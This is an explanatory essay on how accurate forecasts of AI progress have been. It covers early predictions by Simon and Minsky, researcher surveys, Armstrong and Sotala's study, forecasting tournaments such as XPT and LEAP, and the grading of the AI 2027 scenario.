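For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early predictions back to their original sources. These are the best known, along with several by the mathematician I. J. Good:

| Who and when | Prediction | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
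| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines start to design better machines in 1978 | 1978 |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 |
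| Good, 1970 | A machine that far surpasses the cleverest person, "c. 1994 ± 10" | 2004 |

Simon's chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. Some early researchers had believed that a machine able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon's 1960 sentence was a forecast of human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines can also do, if the machines are more useful elsewhere. So although Simon's employment forecast was moderate, his technical forecast was as bold as it sounds, and it was plainly wrong in 1980.

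The boldest prediction may have been invented. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Darrach's article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

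Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that building an intelligent system might take between four and 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so it doesn't show that he held this view around 1970. There is no dispute that he made the 1967 prediction, which was wrong.

Not everyone in computing shared this optimism. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to expect more of computers. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, asked whether he would live to see it. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to publish a date. If so, the surviving predictions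 make the field look more hopeful than it was.

Few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolations of computing power.

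### Polls of researchers from 1972 to 2009

The 1972 poll is better evidence of what researchers in general believed. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported answers from British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives slightly different figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of respondents.

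The 20-year answers failed in 1992 and the 50-year answers in 2022, so about three in five respondents were too optimistic. It is hard to say by how much. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the poll seems to have offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so anyone who expected 35 years had to round up or down. If the minority of researchers who think human-level AI already exists are right, respondents who meant 50 years were off by only a few years.

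The 42% who chose more than 50 years were right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2022. But that answer had no upper limit, so the poll doesn't distinguish someone who expected it in 2030 from someone who expected it in 2500.

The poll also counts against the idea that researchers have always been wildly optimistic. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) pointed out that the poll's median of 50 years was longer than in almost all later surveys up to then, which mostly gave 30 to 40. In 2015, nearly three-quarters of the poll's predictions could still come true. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* warns that Michie said little about how the poll worked, and it isn't clear that he ran it himself.

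Participants at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research were even more doubtful. They voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for more than 50 years away and 50 were for never. Only six were for within ten years, a prediction that proved wrong.

Some old predicted dates were probably too late. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference estimated that AI had a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Language models were passing much harder school exams by 2023.

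### Armstrong and Sotala's study

The claim that AI is always about 20 years away owes much to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The paper used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

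Stuart Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the 50% date if someone gave a probability. If someone gave a date only for AI slightly below human level or far above it, he used that date unchanged.

Of the 95 dates, 34 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, a large share for a ten-year span. Armstrong and Sotala mention a possible motive, which is that a researcher who predicts AI in 20 years makes his work seem relevant without risking embarrassment during his current career. But they call the evidence for such a preference weak, and nearly two-thirds of the dates fell outside the span. Armstrong's midpoint rule may also have added to the cluster, since it could turn a vague "within 40 years" into a forecast of 20.

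They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the person's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the person's expected death.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a second test that also counts against the law. The correlation between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI was almost zero (−0.017). If people tended to predict that AI would arrive at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about 40 years longer than a 70-year-old would.

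AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing surveys, duplicates and repeat predictions by the same person. The sample is still narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for predictions worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. People who knew other researchers might have found quite different dates.

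### The error about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging conclusion, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was based on a mistake. It had suggested that AI researchers had no useful knowledge of when AI would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read a column headed "expert authority" as a list of experts, but it showed how each person had reached a prediction, for instance by intuition rather than from a model.

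As a result, some people appeared in both groups. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted as an expert when he gave no reasons and as a non-expert when he gave some. The *Life* journalist Darrach counted as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert. Both authors accept that the finding was wrong. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blames a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data, and adds that Grace could spot the error only because they had published the spreadsheet.

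Armstrong then recounted the predictions by what people actually did, and Grace published the result:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

In AI Impacts' version of the data, AGI researchers who made predictions from 2000 onwards had a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. One group had just 13 people and the other 16. The AGI researchers' earlier dates may reflect who joins their field more than what they learn there. We can't yet tell which group is more accurate, because nearly all of these dates are still to come.

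Short-range predictions fail first, so failed predictions should be shorter on average than the whole collection, even if people's habits never change. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in ten years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, three ten-year predictions would have failed, along with two 20-year predictions and one 30-year prediction. For this reason, another of Armstrong and Sotala's inferences doesn't hold. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 had waiting times much like those of the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent predictions had the same flaws. AI Impacts argues that this similarity means recent predictions must differ from older ones.

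### Why the record is hard to score

Few of the old predictions stated a probability. Most people named only a year, and it is unclear whether they were nearly certain or guessing. Even with stated probabilities, a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether someone who gave AI a 60% chance by 2000 was a worse forecaster than someone who gave it 40%.

The forecasters also meant different things by human-level AI. Grace (2015) found in *Update on all the AI predictions* that some meant an almost perfect copy of a person, others meant a program that could undercut a worker on price, and some required consciousness. She also looked for the reasoning behind the dates and found little, so she suspects that most were gut reactions.

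The largest problem is that long-range predictions take a long time to fail. A forecast of 2050 can be proven wrong before 2050 only if AI arrives early. The median date in Armstrong and Sotala's collection was 2030, so about half of the predicted dates have not yet arrived. People who gave distant dates therefore have a better record so far than Simon or Minsky, but this does not yet show that their forecasts were more accurate. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a forecast of 2060 made in 2010 will have been off by 30 years, as much as Simon's chess prediction was.

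### Long-range forecasts of other technologies

Experts' AI dates would deserve more trust if experts could predict other technologies decades ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found several studies that had gone back to check large collections of them. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of these studies, including a follow-up he had commissioned.

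In a 2002 study, Richard Albright assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in a 1967 book were very likely by 2000. Reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. This is encouraging for forecasts about computers, although human-level AI is a bigger leap than most items on such a list.

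Muehlhauser mainly objects that the accuracy rates in these studies mean little by themselves. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%, but most long-range forecasters gave no figure. A forecaster can also score highly by predicting only easy things. Few of the studies compare the forecasts with a fair baseline, such as a simple continuation of past trends.

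Some long-range forecasts were both precise and accurate. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 4% of the true figure. But population changes slowly and has a long record to extrapolate from. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is more like the predictions of human-level AI, and it is too vague to score. A chess computer might count, or a program that does well only on IQ tests.

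The best-designed research comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics. Muehlhauser found that their accuracy declined towards chance at longer range, but by less than he had assumed. People often cite the research as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years, but "long-term" in Tetlock's 2005 results mostly meant three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. His later work on superforecasters covered even shorter periods, mostly one to six months.

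### "AI has always been 20 years away"

In 1972, experts typically expected human-level AI in 50 years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Even in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, only about a third of the dates were roughly 20 years ahead. The claim that experts have always put AI 20 years away, which sceptics sometimes use to dismiss today's dates, is therefore mostly false.

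AI Impacts found that people who made predictions before 2000 expected to wait about as long for human-level AI as those who made them later, which suggests that people weren't paying much attention to events. However, most of those predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so they are weak evidence about the longer run. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. This supports the view that the pioneers were unusually optimistic, but it doesn't show that everyone since has repeated their mistake.

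Repeating "20 years" isn't necessarily irrational either. A forecaster might think AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, no matter how many years have passed without it. Her median forecast would then be 20 years away, and it would still be 20 years away each time she was asked, until AI arrived.

A forecaster who always gives even odds of human-level AI within 20 years should doubt that figure after a long run of disappointment. If she had been right in 1960, the chance of no such AI by 2020 would have been one in eight, because three 20-year periods would have had to pass without it, each with a chance of one in two. If a rival who always gave even odds within 60 years had been right, the chance would have been one in two. The lack of human-level AI by 2020 was therefore four times as likely under the rival's forecast, which is a good reason to distrust a forecast based only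 on the feeling that AI must be about 20 years off.

The failure of old predictions is a weaker reason to dismiss a forecast based on new evidence. In the 1960s, optimists relied on false beliefs, such as that chess was the key to intelligence or that scientists would soon understand how people think. Someone might now expect human-level AI within ten years because AI systems can already do research tasks that take experts days. That forecast may also be wrong, but Simon's error doesn't show that it is, so critics have to examine the new argument.

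Even if today's predicted dates were uninformative, that wouldn't show that AI is far away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain of any predicted date. A planner who took that advice would have to give more weight to both very early and very late dates.

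## How accurate have recent expert forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, experts have mostly expected AI's scores on difficult tests to rise more slowly than they did, and superforecasters have usually been further off than experts. Outside the laboratory, AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, while public concern grew more slowly. These results are only weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. In a survey about progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

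### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 172 questions, on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of them had a known answer by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

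| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

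The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the four forecasting errors are not independent. Still, both groups erred in the same direction every time, and the superforecasters' errors were larger.

The superforecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Domain experts were even more optimistic, forecasting $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes.

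Experts therefore predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may be due as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge of it.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

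Individual participants, however, did not beat the very simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Their success therefore does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

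The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had already found the same bias in forecasting contests that began in mid-2021. Sarma and colleagues recount that AI experts and superforecasters both gave very low probabilities to the scores that models went on to reach on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

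Accounts of Steinhardt's contests differ on who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind made the largest errors, and that Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Sarma and colleagues' account is more detailed and more consistent with the results of the later tournament.

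### Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys asked about narrow tasks as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and some of the forecast dates have now arrived. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which researchers expected 20 of 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years, or by mid-2026. The survey team noted at the time that these forecasts would eventually show how reliable the experts were.

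The table below gives the year by which researchers thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, or a chance of 50% or more for the two milestones from 2023. The quoted phrases are the survey papers' summaries of longer questions.

| Milestone | Asked in | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "translating languages" | 2016 | 2024 | Probably met on time |
| "writing high-school essays" | 2016 | 2026 | Met early, around the end of 2022 |
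| "driving a truck" | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| "working in retail" | 2016 | 2031 | Not yet due |
| "writing a bestselling book" | 2016 | 2049 | Not yet due |
| "working as a surgeon" | 2016 | 2053 | Not yet due |
| "autonomously fine-tuning an open-source LLM" | 2023 | 2028 | Probably met early |
| "coding an entire payment processing site from scratch" | 2023 | 2028 | Hard to judge |
| Solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet confirmed |

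These short phrases leave out conditions that affect the score. The translation task, for example, compares the machine with a fluent amateur, not a professional.

The condition matters most for the Go task, which Grace and colleagues label "Beat humans at Go (after same # games)" in a chart. The survey opened in May 2016, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, so respondents knew that a machine could win. They were forecasting when a machine could win after training on no more games than a human player has played. AlphaGo had learnt from millions of games, so its victory doesn't show that the researchers' date for this task was too late.

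It is also hard to tell exactly when a task becomes feasible. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A laboratory might have been able to build the payment site long before anyone tried, and a site that looks finished might not be safe enough to handle real money.

Forecasts of when AI would write good school essays show that newer information doesn't always help. In 2016, researchers expected this by 2026. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, those who answered in mid-2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, still thought it would take years. By the survey's definition, the task was probably already feasible when they answered.

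The largest apparent error is in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems. Mathematicians could take several years to confirm the result, but if it holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

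A few memorable tasks can't show how accurate the researchers were overall. That would require scoring all 20 milestones they expected within ten years. They gave each at least a 50% chance, so if they were well calibrated, we would expect at least ten to have been met by mid-2026, and some misses would be normal.

The researchers' revised forecasts suggest that progress on many of these tasks was at first slower than they had expected. By 2023 they had given later dates for most of the tasks from 2016 and for three of the four occupations in the survey (truck drivers, shop salespeople and surgeons). They gave an earlier date for the fourth occupation, AI researchers.

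Of these occupations, truck driving had the earliest forecast date in 2016, so it will be the first test of the researchers' accuracy. The date to check against is 2027, which the paper's abstract gives. A supplementary table puts truck driving 31 to 46 years away and surgery 10 to 20, but its row labels appear to be mixed up.

Individual forecasts also change a good deal, even when the group's average barely moves. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed too few of the 2016 respondents to show this clearly, but LEAP has a larger sample. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 15% of LEAP participants raised their rating of AI's importance in 2040 by more than one level on the ten-level scale, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level after the same nine months of AI news.

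### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP began in 2025, but AI has already passed several of its forecasts for the end of 2026. One was for the time horizon on software tasks published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. LEAP's question used a rate of 80%. The public, experts and superforecasters all expected the record to roughly double by the end of 2026 from the 1.5 hours it stood at when the survey opened on 20 April.

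On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This passed the public's forecast of 3 hours and nearly reached the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. The jump is partly due to when METR publishes its measurements, so it exaggerates how fast the technology changed in those 18 days. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year and thinks AI is on track to reach that.

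LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems, but both are far above the forecast for 2026.

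The 33% result is less dramatic than it looks because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader's comment on the institute's article explains. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Earlier models had each solved only one problem, but different ones, for a combined total of three. On a test this small, a few lucky answers can make a cautious forecast look far too low. Even so, the experts had expected the score to take five years to reach 33%.

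On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score had already reached 40% at the end of 2025 and rose to 94% by September 2026.

LEAP's panelists underestimated some practical measures too. Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) But most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

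Todd gives two reasons why his own early forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and at the start of 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast low scores can grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and adds two more points for the next interval will quickly fall behind.

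Todd's account is informal and he chose which forecasts to discuss, but he is fairly open about his misses. Of five LEAP forecasts he checked, three were within the range he had given and two were much too low. His prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too optimistic.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would progress that year. The 421 people who took part were not a cross-section of experts. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and few had more than five years' experience in AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than most published AI researchers do. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

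| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
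| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judges that the forecasters were mostly right about the benchmarks. They were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but 20 points too low on Cybench and almost 13 too low on OSWorld, so Epoch's judgement is slightly generous. On FrontierMath, these self-selected enthusiasts did better than the carefully chosen LEAP panel, most of whose members later forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 despite having more recent information.

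The forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that scores usually rise fast once a model has solved most of a test, and that companies were training their models to do well on this one. But all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to do better than all of them combined to reach the forecast of 88%.

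The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow about 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct figure would have produced about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for around two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in one year, which few people had thought possible.

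Forecasters also expected the public to worry about technology more than it did. Some thought job losses and fears about AI safety would make technology a leading political issue within the year. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply chose a small round number, such as 1% or 2%.

Forecasters also answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many forecasters doubted that a model could give people without expert training meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

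On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one participant reported a similar pattern in their own forecasts, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. People often criticize AI forecasters for the opposite, expecting too much practical use and too little progress on tests.

### Where AI progressed more slowly than forecast

AI has progressed more slowly than the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a step predicted to take two years would take about three. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70–90%.

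Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the result depends on how they average the predictions. Averaging by category gives roughly 60–65%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. They prefer the lower estimate, which is less favorable to them.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on some measures and slower progress on others. It expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It also expected a company to be worth $500 billion about four months before OpenAI was. But OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was around $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion that *AI 2027* had predicted for the largest AI company.

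Some well-known public predictions failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The other three missed predictions were for 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, was correct.

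This unsigned website is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because it collects the most attention-grabbing predictions and has settled few of them. It also counts a prediction as missed whether it comes true a month late or never. Todd views company leaders more favorably, and thinks that anyone who allowed 6 to 18 months for what they promised within six would have done quite well recently. His rule could hold for the promises about programming, but not for the prediction about radiologists, which was due in 2021.

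### Does short-run accuracy say anything about human-level AI?

People who forecast the next year of AI progress well may not be reliable about the next 30. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters in the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for about that year.

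The survey's own results weaken the inference. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast 2025 slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. If both groups forecast 2025 equally well, their accuracy that year can't show which is right about HLMI.

People can agree on future test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to score 90% on a programming test by the end of 2027. One thinks a system that good could replace most programmers, so she expects HLMI in 2031. The other thinks the test omits most of what programmers do, so he expects HLMI in 2060. If AI reaches 90% by then, both were right about the score, and neither has a reason to change their HLMI date.

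Epoch AI describes a real disagreement of this kind. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has given a median date of around 2031 for AGI, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI.

By the end of 2025 the best AI result on RE-Bench was above the human baseline, although it covered only five of the seven tasks. A sceptic might still discount a high score, because the tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many pieces of work at once. A model could therefore beat human experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to do their jobs.

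The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because someone can expect it soon and think it will be safe. Many of the resolved questions also had nothing to do with AI, so participants could score well by knowing about nuclear weapons or the price of hydrogen.

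The underestimates still matter for anyone who chose a late date because they expected slow progress. A researcher might have put HLMI in the 2060s because he thought machines would not do original mathematics until the 2050s. If OpenAI's proof is correct, he should now choose an earlier date. A colleague who chose the same date because she expects robots to struggle with house wiring has much less reason to change it.

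Lifland and Kokotajlo use their short-run results to calculate new dates. *AI 2027* described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moves the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The calculation assumes that the scenario has the right sequence of events and is wrong only about their speed. Checking predictions about 2025 can't test that assumption, because the scenario's most disputed step, in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, was still two years away.

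These errors support greater uncertainty more than they support any particular date. Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* summarises a 2026 report by an international panel that reviews AI every five years. The panel concluded that few people had foreseen the current state of AI even five years earlier, and that the next five years would be just as surprising if the pace continued. Forecasters who made such large errors over five years have little basis for giving narrow ranges in forecasts over 25 years.

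More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%.

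## Do people stop thinking about a technology when its date is distant?

Experiments give little support to the idea that people worry less about a technology because its date is distant. In a 2024 experiment, Americans who read that AI would take people's jobs by 2026 were generally no more worried than those who read that this would happen by 2060. Researchers have hardly studied the separate question of whether people stop thinking about a distant technology.

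The claim has three steps:

1. A later date makes the technology feel more remote.
2. People feel less concern about something remote, or pay it less attention.
3. People who are less concerned give less support to action, such as new laws or spending.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. A teacher who hears that AI could do her job by 2060 might feel that date is far off and still worry for her pupils' sake. Or she might stop worrying but still support free retraining because she thinks it is good policy anyway.

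### How distance might reduce concern or delay action

The best-known explanation for the first two steps is construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant events. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who proposed it, use "psychological distance" to mean how remote an event feels in time, place, social relation or likelihood. In a 1998 experiment, they asked students to imagine everyday activities, such as locking a door, in either the near or the distant future. Those who imagined the distant future were more likely to choose a description of the activity's purpose ("securing the house") over one of its method ("putting a key in the lock").

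In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments on distance and abstraction and found a medium-sized effect. In 2022 Maier and colleagues adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results and concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated both the effect and the evidence for it.

Even if a distant date makes people think about a technology more abstractly, they are still thinking about it. Someone who pictures AI in 2060 might skip the details of her own job and wonder what people would live for without work, which could worry her more.

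A simpler explanation is that people often discount the future, giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of r per year, something t years away has 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ of the weight it would have today. In a 1994 report on surveys of about 3,000 US households, Cropper, Aydede and Portney found that the median respondent valued saving one life today as much as saving six lives in 25 years or 45 lives in 100 years. The first answer implies a discount rate of about 7.4% a year and the second about 3.9%. Even at the lower rate, a job loss in 2060 would weigh about a quarter as much as one in 2026.

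In 2003 Shane Frederick showed that these rates depend heavily on how researchers ask the question, and that under some wordings most people value future lives as much as present ones. Discount rates measure how much an outcome matters to people, and that may not determine how often they think about it.

People may also have a limited capacity for worry, which psychologists call the "finite pool of worry". Worrying about rent or illness would then leave little room for worrying about a technology that may be decades away. The COVID-19 pandemic tested this idea by giving people a large new worry. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. This is evidence against a small, fixed pool, but climate change was already a familiar worry in Britain by 2019, and a newer concern might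 be easier to displace.

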